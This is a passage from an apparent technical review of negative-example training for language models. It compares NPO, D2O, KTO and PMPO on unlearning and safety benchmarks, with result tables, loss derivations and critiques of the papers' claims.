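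The second measure, model utility, combines nine scores. It uses three sets of questions, about the retained invented authors, real authors and general world facts. Each set produces three scores: the probability of the correct answer, a truth-ratio score, and the overlap in wording between the model's answer and the correct one (ROUGE). Utility is the harmonic mean of the nine scores, so a single very low score reduces it sharply. For example, eight scores of 0.8 and one of 0.01 give a utility of 0.08.

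Maini and colleagues left harmful behavior out of TOFU because they considered alignment a separate field. The benchmark tests whether a model can unlearn facts about particular people, which is a narrower task than learning not to give harmful answers to new prompts.

### Results for forgetting 5%, 10% and more

Maini and colleagues tested GA alone, GA with a retain loss, GA with a KL penalty on retained data, and training the model to reply that it doesn't know. None of these methods worked well. With Llama 2 7B, forget quality on the 1% forget set never exceeded 0.01, and models often produced gibberish after two passes through larger forget sets. One answer about an author's career ended in "running running running". GA with a retain loss did more damage to knowledge that was more similar to the forget set. Performance fell most on the retained authors, less on real authors and hardly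 at all on world facts.

Zhang and colleagues used the chat version of the same model, trained each method for ten passes through the forget set and averaged the results over five runs. At 1%, some of the older methods passed the 0.05 threshold, but GA's forget quality peaked at the sixth update and then fell rapidly. At 5%, only versions of NPO passed. At 10%, every older method failed the test, and only NPO with a retain loss forgot a meaningful amount while preserving utility well.

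The comparison shows each method at the pass where its forget quality was highest. In practice, nobody could identify that pass without already having the retrained model. This choice should help GA more than NPO, though, because GA's forget quality peaked only briefly while NPO's plateaued.

Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, who proposed a successor to NPO, give exact figures for the same model and the 5% task:

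| Training | Forget quality | Model utility | ROUGE, retained authors | ROUGE, world facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.00 | 0.62 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Retrained without the forgotten authors | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| GA | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| GA and retain loss | 4 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.88 |
| NPO and retain loss | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.90 |

With a retain loss, GA and NPO preserve almost the same utility. On the forgotten authors, NPO leaves truth ratios similar to those of a model never trained on those authors, while GA pushes the ratios past that level.

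The utility score also considerably understates the damage from NPO. It falls only from 0.62 to 0.57, but the overlap with correct answers about retained authors drops by about half, from 0.98 to 0.47. The model keeps most of its general world knowledge but loses much of the information about the authors it was supposed to retain.

NPO gave better answers than the older methods. In Zhang and colleagues' samples, NPO with a retain loss gives fluent but false answers about authors the model was trained to forget, and correct answers to other questions. GA tends to produce gibberish, and methods that train on "I don't know" also give that reply to commonsense questions. However, Fan and colleagues found repeated text in some of the NPO model's answers about the forgotten authors.

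Zhang and colleagues then enlarged the forget set beyond what TOFU was designed for. At 20% and 30%, NPO with a retain loss was the only method to pass the 0.05 threshold. At 50%, its forget quality was about 0.001 when the two losses had equal weight. It passed when they raised the weight of the retain loss to 5, and at 90% it passed with a weight of 12. Utility stayed above 0.55 in both cases. All the tests beyond 10% measured forgetting only on the 20 authors in the standard 10% set, because TOFU already supplied reworded and false answers for them, so the results cover only part of each larger forget set.

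### Why a retain loss improves forgetting

A retain loss pulls the model towards text it should keep. Zhang and colleagues varied its weight from 0 to 5 on the 10% task and found that utility rose throughout, as expected. Forget quality also rose until the weight reached about 2, and then fell. The initial rise is less expected, because a retain loss might seem likely to work against forgetting.

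They conjecture that the two losses affect different parts of an answer. In the sentence "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction," NPO applies one weight to the whole response, so it lowers the probability of the phrase "writes in the genre of" along with the genre itself. Answers about retained authors contain many of the same phrases, so the retain loss raises their probability again. Nothing in the retained data restores the connection between this author and historical fiction. The model then produces a well-formed sentence with a wrong genre, as the retrained model would, and forget quality measures that resemblance. If the retain loss is weighted too heavily, NPO probably contributes too little to each update to remove the facts.

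The explanation is plausible but untested, since the experiment varies only the weight and doesn't track separate parts of the answers. It also needs to account for why GA did badly with the same retain loss. A likely reason is that NPO's fading weight lets the retain loss gradually take over, which it can't do with GA.

The model's drift on the forget set fits this account. Zhang and colleagues measured the KL divergence between the original and unlearned models on those questions. It exploded under GA, with or without a retain loss, but grew slowly under NPO and settled at a moderate level. The learning rate also declined steadily during training, which would help any method settle, but the divergence still exploded under GA with the same schedule. They conclude that maximizing this divergence, as some earlier work had done, is the wrong goal, because a model can forget a fact and still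 write normal sentences.

The best NPO results on TOFU come from positive as well as negative examples. The retain loss trains the model on correct answers about other authors, in the same format as the answers it must forget. The retrained model that defines success on the benchmark was trained on these same retained answers, so the retain loss partly repeats its training. The method relied more on this loss as the forget set grew. In the 90% experiment, answers about 20 retained authors had twelve times the weight of the negative examples.

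A developer who wants to remove harmful behavior has no equally close set of data to retain. Maini and colleagues expected that finding a suitable retain set would be difficult in real unlearning, and suggested text similar in meaning to the forget set as a good candidate.

### Tests on books and news articles

In *MUSE*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested NPO on longer, real texts, with and without retained data. They fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter models on BBC news articles or on the Harry Potter books and related material, then tried to remove some of the articles or the books themselves. The retained data were other articles in the news experiments and material from a Harry Potter fan encyclopedia in the book experiments. NPO used β = 0.1. The scores below measure the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones, from 0 to 100, so a good method should score close to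 the retrained model in every column.

| Training | Retained news | Retained book facts | Forgotten news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 55.2 | 66.9 | 63.9 |
| Retrained without the forgotten text | 55.0 | 74.5 | 33.1 |
| GA | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| NPO | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GA and retain loss | 27.3 | 10.7 | 31.0 |
| NPO and retain loss | 40.5 | 22.8 | 54.6 |
| GA and KL penalty on retained data | 44.8 | 37.2 | 50.2 |
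| NPO and KL penalty on retained data | 45.4 | 44.6 | 49.0 |

Without retained data, NPO collapsed as completely as GA. Lee and colleagues checked utility after each pass through the forget set and stopped training once it fell below that of the retrained model, so NPO's score on retained news must have dropped from at least 55.0 to zero within a single pass. The size of the forget set may be the cause. It contains about 0.8 million tokens of news, compared with about 0.15 million in all of TOFU, and a gradient that shrinks without reaching zero can still do a great deal of damage over many updates. The study didn't vary β or the number of updates to check this.

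With retained data, NPO kept more utility than GA in all four comparisons, although the difference was negligible with the KL penalty on news. On news, NPO also left much of the knowledge it was meant to remove. With a retain loss, it almost eliminated verbatim recitation of the articles, lowering that score from 58.4 to 1.2, but the model still answered questions about them far better than the retrained model did.

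Lee and colleagues also measured whether someone could tell that the model had once trained on the forgotten text. Their measure is zero when the text looks as familiar to the model as it does to the retrained model. For news, it was −99.8 before unlearning. NPO with the KL penalty barely changed it, at −95.8, while NPO with the retain loss overshot to 105.8. In the second case, the model assigned the articles such low probability that this revealed it had trained on them. NPO makes smaller updates as a text's likelihood falls, without accounting for how likely the text would be under a model that had never seen it.

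Later comparisons mostly agree with these results. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) reproduces figures for the news task in which GA loses all utility, while NPO keeps some but leaves clear signs of what it removed. *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026) also reports a complete loss of utility for GA, even with retained data. On the Harry Potter task, that study gave NPO with a KL penalty a score of 54.4 for verbatim recitation, while Lee and colleagues reported 17.0, so the amount of forgetting depends heavily on the details of training. NPO's slower push also weakens forgetting, and *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) found that GA removes the targeted data more strongly than NPO.

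*Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning* (2025) cautions against drawing firm conclusions from this benchmark because its questions cover only a small part of the text that a model is supposed to forget. This limited coverage is a good reason to doubt claims of successful forgetting, since the model may still know facts that were not tested. It matters less for the collapse of NPO without retained data, which left the model unable to answer questions about text it should have kept.

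## Distributional dispreference optimization

NPO can collapse unless training also includes text to retain. In distributional dispreference optimization (D2O), the model writes this text. It generates eleven answers to each prompt, and training favors them over one answer that people labeled unsafe. Duan and colleagues proposed D2O in March 2024, a month before NPO. The CRINGE loss had already taken single replacement tokens from the model's own predictions, but D2O uses complete answers.

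### The case against human-preferred answers

The dataset in these experiments, PKU-SafeRLHF, also contains answers that people preferred. It has separate human judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness, and a later paper, *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024), trains one preference model on each. Duan and colleagues discarded the preferred answers because they considered these too noisy. They count a preferred answer as noisy if a classifier rates it toxic or if it is more harmful than the rejected answer.

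Much of the noise comes from asking annotators to choose the safer of two answers when both may be unsafe. Both answers were unsafe in 47% of the PKU-SafeRLHF pairs, only one was safe in 37%, and both were safe in 16%. A reward model gave the preferred answer the higher score in only 55% of pairs.

Duan and colleagues also ran a toxicity classifier on the preferred answers in PKU-SafeRLHF and in HH, an older dataset from Anthropic. It flagged 34% in one dataset and 8% in the other, but the paper is inconsistent about which is which. The higher figure probably belongs to PKU-SafeRLHF. The classifier flagged 41% of all answers there, so if it had flagged only 8% of the preferred half, it would have had to flag 73% of the other half. That is unlikely, because it flagged only 47% of the answers that people had labeled unsafe.

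*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) later found even more noise. It used GPT-4o-mini to judge about 43,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, and the model rated 82% of the preferred answers unsafe. Only 16% of the pairs had a safe preferred answer and an unsafe rejected one.

Duan and colleagues argue that such data harm DPO in two ways. First, DPO raises the likelihood of the preferred answer, so it can teach the model a harmful answer if the preferred one is harmful. Second, when two answers are almost equally harmful, the weight DPO gives the pair stops being informative. The first argument is sound. The second is weaker because that weight depends on how far the model has moved from its reference on the two answers, not on how harmful they are, so it is 0.5 for every pair at the start of training.

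They expect negative labels to be more reliable, partly because psychologists have found that people notice bad things more readily than good ones. A bad example also has a lower standard to meet, since it only has to contain some harm, whereas a good example should contain none.

But Duan and colleagues' own check is only limited evidence that the negatives are reliable, because the classifier missed more than half of the answers that people had labeled unsafe. Either the classifier overlooks subtle harm or many of the labels are wrong. They acknowledge that they did not study noise in the negatives. The reliability of rejected answers also varies by dataset. In the 2026 check, GPT-4o-mini rated only 2% of the rejected answers in PKU-SafeRLHF safe, but 87% of those in HH, so using HH's rejected answers as negatives would mostly train a model away from safe answers.

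### The loss

For a prompt x, let y₋ be the answer labeled unsafe and y₁ to y_K the model's own answers. The D2O loss is

L = −log σ( (β/K) Σ log [π(yᵢ|x)/π_ref⁻(yᵢ|x)] − α log [π(y₋|x)/π_ref⁺(y₋|x)] )

The first term measures how much more likely the model's own answers are, on average, than under a reference model. The second measures the same for the unsafe answer. The loss falls when the first term rises or the second falls, and β and α set their relative strength. The loss reduces to the DPO loss if one human-preferred answer replaces the average, both terms use the same reference model, and α equals β. Removing the first term gives the NPO loss, up to a constant.

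In principle, the two terms use different reference models. The reference for the model's own answers, π_ref⁻, should be relatively harmful, such as the original model. The reference for the unsafe answer, π_ref⁺, should be safer, such as the model from the previous pass through the data. In the main experiments, Duan and colleagues used the original model for both to save computation.

The choice of reference matters less than the formula suggests, as the gradient shows. A training step moves the model's parameters in the direction

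w · [ (β/K) Σ ∇log π(yᵢ|x) − α ∇log π(y₋|x) ]

where the weight w is σ of the second term minus the first. Since the reference models are frozen, they affect only w, which determines how strongly each prompt counts and when training on it fades out.

Like DPO's loss, this loss depends only on a difference, so it can fall because the model's own answers become more likely, even if the unsafe answer does not become less likely. The content of the model's own answers therefore matters a great deal.

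### What averaging does to a bad sample

Some of the model's own answers may be harmful. Duan and colleagues argue that averaging dilutes their effect, since one harmful answer among eleven contributes only an eleventh of the upward push. This alone doesn't distinguish D2O from DPO. If DPO trained on the same eleven answers in separate pairs, each answer would also supply one of eleven pushes.

DPO computes a separate weight for each pair, which is largest when the preferred answer's likelihood has risen least relative to the rejected answer's. D2O gives all the answers to a prompt the same weight. Suppose a model has written two safe answers and one harmful answer. The harmful answer resembles the labeled negative, so training has made both of them less likely. Let α = β = 0.1, and let the labeled negative's scaled log-ratio (0.1 times the change in its log-likelihood) be −2. The pushes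 below omit the common factor β.

| Model's own answer | Scaled log-ratio | Upward push, three DPO pairs | Upward push, D2O |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.016 | 0.040 |
| Safe | 1 | 0.016 | 0.040 |
| Harmful | −2 | 0.167 | 0.040 |

When DPO trains on separate pairs, the harmful answer receives 84% of the total upward push, because DPO treats it as a preferred answer that the model still ranks too low. In D2O it receives a third. However, the shared weight also prevents D2O from pushing harder on a good answer that loses likelihood because it resembles the negative, as DPO would.

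Averaging also can't correct a fault that most of the answers share. If eight of the eleven answers are harmful, most of the upward pressure on probability goes to harmful text.

Duan and colleagues report that D2O's training loss fell faster and more smoothly than DPO's, and they credit this to the lack of wrong labels. An average over eleven answers would fluctuate less even with perfect labels, so the smoother curve is weak evidence about label noise.

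### The claimed bound on DPO

Duan and colleagues also present a theorem, in which they claim that D2O learns a Bradley–Terry preference between two distributions over answers, the current model and the human negatives. They say that when α equals β and there is a single reference model, this preference probability is an upper bound on the average preference probability in DPO.

Let the margin zᵢ be the scaled log-ratio of the model's answer yᵢ minus that of the negative. D2O applies σ to the average margin, whereas the DPO preference model applies σ to each margin and then averages. The proof needs the first quantity to be at least as large as the second:

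σ(average of zᵢ) ≥ average of σ(zᵢ)

Jensen's inequality guarantees this for a concave function, one whose graph bends downward. But σ is concave only for positive inputs. For negative inputs it bends upward and the inequality reverses. The loss uses log σ, which is concave everywhere. Two pairs of margins show the difference:

| Margins | σ of the average | Average of σ | D2O loss | Average DPO loss |
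|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| −1 and −3 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 2.13 | 2.18 |

The claimed bound holds in the first row and fails in the second. It is guaranteed when every margin is positive, which is more likely late in training, after the model has learned to favor its own answers over the negatives. For any margins, the D2O loss is never larger than the average DPO loss on the same answers. This means the D2O preference probability is an upper bound on the geometric mean of the DPO preference probabilities, which is never larger than the ordinary average used in the theorem.

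Even the corrected bound gives no reason to expect safer answers from D2O, because minimizing a lower bound on the DPO loss may leave the DPO loss itself high. Duan and colleagues say their experiments justify the theorem because D2O did better than DPO on the same data, but the bound does not predict which method will do better.

### Results on Alpaca-7B

The main experiment used Alpaca-7B, a version of Llama 7B trained to follow instructions. Duan and colleagues took one pair of answers for each of the 14,016 training prompts in PKU-SafeRLHF and tested on 1,582 other prompts. D2O used only the unsafe answer from each pair, with eleven self-generated answers and α = β = 0.1.

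Two models trained on PKU-SafeRLHF labels scored harmfulness (lower is better) and helpfulness (higher is better). GPT-4 also compared each evaluated model's answers with those of the original Alpaca, with instructions to prioritize harmlessness. Many comparisons were ties, so a win rate below 50% doesn't mean a model got worse. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Training | Harmfulness | Helpfulness | Wins over Alpaca | MMLU |
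|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Alpaca) | 1.36 | −11.86 | – | 38.6 |
| Gradient ascent on human negatives | 1.21 | −12.01 | 20.1% | 38.6 |
| Imitation of human-preferred answers | −0.35 | −12.18 | 35.1% | 33.2 |
| Imitation of the model's own answers | −1.44 | −13.53 | 40.7% | 27.0 |
| DPO, 14,016 human pairs | −1.02 | −13.39 | 32.4% | 38.6 |
| DPO, all 297,394 human pairs | −3.16 | −13.28 | 40.2% | 37.8 |
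| D2O | −4.27 | −13.17 | 61.8% | 38.7 |

D2O reduced harmfulness more than DPO did, although DPO used about twenty times as many labeled pairs, and both lost a similar amount of helpfulness. The model that scored harmfulness was trained on the same dataset that supplied the negatives, so its scores are not independent, and it classified only 70% of test cases correctly. But GPT-4 and a general reward model also ranked D2O first.

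Human ratings gave similar results. Two college students rated 200 answers from each of three models without knowing which model had written each answer. They found D2O the most harmless and about as helpful as DPO trained on all the pairs. Their agreement was very high (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.92, where 1 is perfect), but two raters with similar backgrounds are a small panel.

In Duan and colleagues' experiments, gradient ascent barely changed helpfulness and didn't lower MMLU scores at all, so it seems to have changed the model very little. These figures don't support their description of the result as catastrophic collapse. The baseline combined gradient ascent with a balancing term on TruthfulQA. A similar combination had removed most harmful replies in Yao and colleagues' experiments, so a stronger setting might have made the baseline more competitive with D2O.

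On Qwen2-1.5B, a smaller model, D2O lowered harmfulness from 5.61 to −3.81, while DPO on the 14,016 human pairs lowered it only to 4.30. Phi-3-mini, which had already been trained with DPO before its release, had little harm left to remove, and its score fell from −14.93 to −15.13.

### Taking the method apart

Duan and colleagues then removed or changed one component at a time. One component was the moral instruction added to each prompt when Alpaca wrote its own answers for training, for example to avoid anything dangerous, illegal or racist. The researchers adapted eleven such instructions from Constitutional AI, an Anthropic method in which a model revises its answers according to written principles. Alpaca answered every prompt once under each instruction, producing 154,176 answers. Training and testing used the prompts without the instructions.

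| Variant | Harmfulness | Helpfulness | Wins over Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 1.36 | −11.86 | – |
| Full D2O | −4.27 | −13.17 | 61.8% |
| No new answers during training | −4.21 | −13.12 | 61.8% |
| Average taken outside log σ | −3.39 | −13.39 | 58.7% |
| DPO on separate pairs | −2.97 | −11.88 | 52.4% |
| No self-generated answers | −0.91 | −13.49 | 34.3% |
| Self-generated answers, no moral instructions | 1.09 | −12.45 | 21.8% |

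On-policy sampling, which draws new answers from the model as it improves, made almost no difference, perhaps because most answers were generated before training began, to save time.

The next two variants test the shared weight. DPO on separate pairs, with the same negatives and instructed answers, removed less harm than D2O but did not reduce helpfulness. The variant with the average outside log σ is a closer comparison because it averages eleven separate DPO losses for each prompt, and so differs from D2O only in where the average is taken. It suggests that the shared weight improves the harmfulness score by about 0.9 points and the win rate by three points. This estimate is tentative because the paper prints identical harmfulness, helpfulness and general reward scores for an unrelated variant, so one of the two rows may be a copying error.

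Without any self-generated answers, the loss is the NPO loss on human negatives alone. Duan and colleagues stress how far this variant falls behind D2O, but it improved harmfulness by more than two points over Alpaca and almost matched DPO on 14,016 human pairs. Adding the human-preferred answers therefore helped very little, which is arguably the best evidence in the paper for its starting claim. The variant's results also go against the paper's prediction that this loss would make the model useless, although helpfulness did fall and the ablation leaves out MMLU.

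In the last row, where the model wrote its answers without the moral instructions, D2O ended up close to the untrained Alpaca and did worse than with no self-generated answers.

### Whether the instructed answers are positive examples

The KL divergence helps explain that last row. Let q be the distribution from which the self-generated answers come. The average log-ratio in the first term of the loss is then

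average under q of log(π/π_ref) = KL(q‖π_ref) − KL(q‖π)

Without instructions, q is the original model, so KL(q‖π_ref) is zero and the average can't rise above zero except by memorizing particular samples. The term only keeps the model near its old behavior, much like the KL penalty that Abdolmaleki and colleagues use. Alpaca often answered harmful prompts harmfully, so the term preserved the behavior that the negatives were supposed to remove.

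With instructions, q is a different and safer distribution. The term is then largest when π equals q, meaning the model answers without the instruction as it used to answer with it. Researchers call this context distillation. Unlike a pure anchor, it teaches the model a target behavior.

The paper's wording fits this reading. Duan and colleagues call the answers "positive instances", count them as positives in a table of training data and write that the instructions carry human priors. One of the eleven instructions was to use the tone of a caring friend or therapist, and this appears to have shaped the style of one sample answer. When a user asked for a mean remark, the D2O model replied with sympathy and offered to talk about what the user was going through.

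Other papers treat such answers as positives. In *Is Free Self-Alignment Possible?* (2024), a model answers each question once as a helpful agent and once as a harmful one, and the two answers form a preference pair. *Refining Positive and Toxic Samples for Dual Safety Self-Alignment of LLMs* (2025) has a model write both safe and toxic training samples, and calls the safe ones positive in its title.

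Duan and colleagues point out that they used no stronger model and no reward model to select the answers, and that humans labeled only the negatives. Eleven sentences of instruction also take far less work to write than thousands of approved answers. They list the dependence on instructions as a limitation. They say that using a larger model to write the answers would amount to distilling that model with additional signals. But distilling the same model under a moral instruction also adds a signal, though a weaker one.

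The negatives still contributed a good deal on Alpaca. Imitating the instructed answers without any negatives lowered harmfulness only to −1.44, compared with −4.27 for D2O, and reduced the MMLU score by more than eleven points. Some of that damage may come from the imitation run's learning rate, which was a hundred times higher, and its three passes through the data instead of one. The gap in harmfulness was similar on Qwen2-1.5B, with −0.71 for imitation and −3.81 for D2O.

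The order reversed on Phi-3-mini, where imitating the instructed answers gave a harmfulness of −15.50 and a helpfulness of −0.80, both better than D2O's −15.13 and −2.16. This model was already safe, and the human negatives gave no measurable benefit on these scores.

The training signal in D2O is therefore not purely negative. The instructions describe a good answer in general terms, and most of the benefit depends on them.

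### Costs in computation and helpfulness

D2O needs eleven generated answers for each unsafe one, so every training example contains twelve answers, compared with two in DPO. Duan and colleagues acknowledge this overhead. With only one self-generated answer per prompt, D2O still lowered harmfulness more than DPO on the 14,016 pairs, but helpfulness dropped considerably. Both scores improved with more answers and were best with nine.

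At the reported settings, D2O lowered Alpaca's helpfulness score by 1.31 points, a loss that Duan and colleagues call non-negligible. Slowly updating the reference model for the unsafe answer toward the current model recovered more than half of the loss. However, harmfulness reached only −3.90 with this change, and training had to keep a third model in memory.

The balance also depends heavily on β. Halving it weakens the pull towards the model's own answers relative to the push away from the unsafe one. Harmfulness then dropped to −6.22 and helpfulness to −13.44. Duan and colleagues kept the original value because the general reward model gave higher scores to the answers it produced.

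Good positive examples improved helpfulness more than any of these adjustments. Duan and colleagues had Phi-3-mini correct its own answers and used GPT-4o to keep the better ones. Adding these to D2O raised helpfulness from −2.16 to 0.78 and barely changed harmfulness. This fits the expectation that negative examples mainly teach a model what to avoid, even if D2O's other answers had already given it some guidance on what to write.

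Independent tests of D2O are hard to find. Cheng cites it as a case where specifying what to avoid is enough, but that description fits only the variant trained on the human negatives with no self-generated answers. That variant achieved only about 40% of the full method's reduction in harmfulness.

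## Negative-only KTO and penalties for leaving the reference model

D2O limits the damage from negative examples by generating eleven answers for each one. Two other methods from 2024 use the reference model to limit it. In Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), the reference model determines when training starts to lower a bad response's probability less strongly. PMPO, the Google DeepMind method mentioned at the start, uses a KL penalty to pull the model back toward the reference model.

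### How KTO treats an undesirable response

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, built their loss on prospect theory, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge uncertain outcomes. According to the theory, people measure gains and losses from a reference point, and each further gain or loss matters less to them. KTO needs only single responses labeled desirable or undesirable, not pairs. With r = π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) as before, the loss on an undesirable response is

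L = λ_U · σ( β · (log r − z₀) )

The constant λ_U sets the weight of undesirable examples, and β sets how quickly the curve flattens. The reference point z₀ is KL(current‖reference), which measures how far the current model has moved from the reference model on its own responses.

The loss can never leave the range from 0 to λ_U. Its gradient is the GA gradient, ∇log π(y|x), multiplied by

λ_U · β · s · (1 − s), where s = σ( β · (log r − z₀) )

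The product s(1 − s) is largest when s is one half and approaches zero as s approaches 0 or 1, whereas NPO's weight approaches zero only as s approaches 0. The table compares the two weights with β = 0.1 and z₀ = 0, each as a multiple of its value at the start of training.

| log r | KTO | NPO |
|---|---|---|
| +50 | 0.03 | 1.99 |
| +10 | 0.79 | 1.46 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| −10 | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| −50 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

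For responses that have become rare, the weights in both losses shrink in proportion to r^β, so KTO should also slow the model's divergence without stopping it.

NPO and KTO differ when a bad response has become much more likely than it was under the reference model. NPO's gradient weight then rises to as much as twice its value at the reference model, while KTO's falls toward zero. Ethayarajh and colleagues see KTO's behavior as a possible advantage, because an example that training can't fit may be mislabeled. They acknowledge that KTO could also fail to fit examples that are hard to learn but necessary, and suggest countering this with a lower β and more passes through the data.

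"Too likely" here means more likely than under the reference model, whatever the absolute probability. A harmful reply with a probability of 0.9 still gets the full push down at the start of training, because the current and reference models are identical and log r is zero. The push can fade later if other updates make the reply more likely. With mixed data, those updates may come from similar responses labeled desirable, and then the bad label may well be the mistake. With negative examples alone, the increase is more likely to come from probability displaced from other bad responses, in which case KTO pushes least on the replies that most need correcting.

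The reference point also weakens the push on most bad responses as the model drifts. If β = 0.1 and the KL divergence has reached 20, a bad response whose own likelihood hasn't changed gets only 42% of the original push. This slows the drift but doesn't reverse it. The training procedure treats z₀ as a constant when it computes the gradient, so the gradient has no term for reducing the divergence. KTO with negative examples alone therefore has no anchor, in the sense used so far.

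Computing z₀ properly would require sampling from the model at every step, which is slow. Ethayarajh and colleagues instead pair each prompt in a small batch with the response to the next prompt, average log r over these mismatched pairs, and replace a negative average with zero. They note that the estimate may be too low if the model learns to avoid undesirable responses whatever the prompt. With negative-only data, every response in the batch is undesirable, so the estimate would probably stay near zero and rarely slow the model's movement away from the reference model.

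### What a constant push does

One of their ablations shows why the shape of the curve matters even when good examples are plentiful. They trained Zephyr, a chat model, on equal numbers of desirable and undesirable responses from the UltraFeedback preference dataset. GSM8K tests school mathematics, and BIG-Bench Hard (BBH) is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

| Training | GSM8K | BBH |
|---|---|---|
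| Before this training | 39.0 | 46.3 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 |
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| KTO, z₀ fixed at zero | 49.5 | 49.0 |
| KTO with −log σ in place of 1 − σ | 42.5 | 43.2 |
| KTO with a straight line in place of σ | 42.0 | 6.1 |

A linear function pushes on every response with constant strength, which amounts to GA on undesirable responses and likelihood training on desirable ones. The BBH score collapsed, even though training used one desirable response for every undesirable one. The MMLU score barely moved (57.3, compared with 58.6 for standard KTO), another case where a multiple-choice test failed to detect severe damage.

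The −log σ version turns the loss on undesirable responses into NPO's loss with a reference point added. It did much worse than standard KTO, but the change also affected the desirable responses, so the result doesn't show which loss is better on negatives alone.

### Training with few good examples or none

KTO has a reputation for working well with few good examples. Ethayarajh and colleagues randomly discarded up to 90% of the desirable responses from Llama 7B's training data and kept all the undesirable ones. KTO still outperformed DPO trained on the full set of pairs.

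However, they compensated for the missing examples by giving the remaining ones more weight. Their rule of thumb, with n_D desirable and n_U undesirable examples, is to keep

λ_D·n_D / (λ_U·n_U) between 1 and 1.5

After discarding 90% of the desirable examples, Ethayarajh and colleagues set λ_D to 13.33 and λ_U to 1. Desirable responses then made up one eleventh of the examples but carried 57% of the total weight. The experiment shows that KTO can work with few desirable examples, which is useful when they are expensive. We can infer little from it about training with no desirable examples, where no choice of weights can satisfy the rule. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest giving undesirable examples more weight than desirable ones for tasks such as preventing toxicity, where avoiding bad outputs matters more than producing good ones.

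Good examples also don't always prevent displacement. Ethayarajh and colleagues warn that if the learning rate is too high, desirable and undesirable responses both lose likelihood.

The imbalance they simulated occurs in practice. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) describes feedback extracted from users' messages in real conversations with chatbots, where negative feedback was far more common than positive. To test whether the negative examples helped, the paper trains a 7-billion-parameter model with KTO. It first restricts the negatives to cases where users pointed out a problem, with or without a correction, assuming these were the strongest signal. It then discards more negatives at random to bring the two classes closer to balance, though a method that needed no positives could have kept all the negatives. The paper concludes that at least some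 categories of the negative data are useful.

Ethayarajh and colleagues also trained KTO on desirable examples alone. The average over six benchmarks was 31.1 with β = 0.1 and 29.6 with β = 0.01, close to the 29.7 from ordinary supervised fine-tuning on such examples. They don't report a matching run on undesirable examples alone.

Zhang and colleagues supplied one when they used KTO as a baseline for NPO on TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors. They changed the loss slightly, to

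L = (2/β) · log( 1 + r^β · exp(−z) )

where z is β times the KL divergence from the reference model on the questions to be forgotten. To estimate it, they measured how the likelihood of "I don't know" answers had changed. With z fixed at zero, this is exactly the NPO loss. A positive z weakens the push and a negative one strengthens it.

This version of KTO failed to reach a forget quality of 0.05 when the task was to forget 5% or 10% of the authors, with or without a retain loss. NPO reached it on both tasks. The comparison does not test standard KTO, because Zhang and colleagues used −log σ, the variant that had performed poorly in the ablation on Zephyr. But it does suggest that the reference point does not help in unlearning. On Zephyr, which had good examples to learn from, removing the reference point lowered the score on each test by about four points. Neither paper tests why the effect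 differs. "I don't know" answers may give a poor estimate of the divergence, because they are stock replies that reveal little about the rest of the model's output.

### Deriving a penalty from the definition of failure

KTO took its reference point from psychology. Abdolmaleki and colleagues instead asked what a model should learn from only its reference model and a list of failures. They call the resulting method PMPO (preference-based maximum a posteriori policy optimization), after an earlier reinforcement learning algorithm.

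Suppose each response y either succeeds (S) or fails (F). A natural goal is to imitate only the reference model's successes. The target distribution is then

q(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · p(S|y,x) / Z

where Z is the share of the reference model's responses that succeed. To match this target, training maximizes the average of log π(y|x) over responses drawn from q. With successes in hand, that is simply supervised fine-tuning on the good responses.

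With only failures, the target looks out of reach. But every response that doesn't fail succeeds, so p(S|y,x) = 1 − p(F|y,x). Substituting this gives

Σ q · log π = (1/Z) · [ Σ π_ref · log π − Σ π_ref · p(F) · log π ]

where the sums run over all responses. The first sum on the right equals −KL(reference‖current) plus a constant that training can't change. Leaving out the constant and the factor 1/Z, which don't affect the best solution for a single prompt, the quantity to maximize is

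J = − Σ π_ref · p(F) · log π − KL(reference‖current)

The first term is gradient ascent on the failures. The second is the anchor, and it follows from the algebra instead of being added as a precaution. Together, they have the same optimum as imitating the successes, although no success appears as a training example. Abdolmaleki and colleagues then give the KL term an adjustable weight, β, in place of 1. (This β has a different role from the one in NPO and KTO.)

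As an answer's probability approaches zero, the reward for lowering it further grows without limit. KL(reference‖current) also grows without limit, so it can balance that reward. KL(current‖reference), the divergence used in RLHF, stays finite even when the answer's probability is zero, so no weight on it, however large, would give this objective a maximum.

Where the penalty applies is equally important. Yao and colleagues' penalty had the same direction but covered only normal prompts, so it didn't directly oppose the push on harmful ones.

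### Three answers and a threshold

Take a prompt with three possible answers, to which the reference model gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Only the third is bad. Counting over all samples from the reference model, the objective is, apart from a constant,

0.5β · log π₁ + 0.3β · log π₂ + 0.2(β − 1) · log π₃

When no coefficient is negative, the best probabilities are proportional to the coefficients.

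| Weight β | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 (bad) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.17 |
| Below 1 | no optimum | no optimum | no optimum |

At β = 1, the bad answer's probability falls to zero and the other answers keep their original ratio of 5 to 3. Targeted negative training aims for the same result one token at a time.

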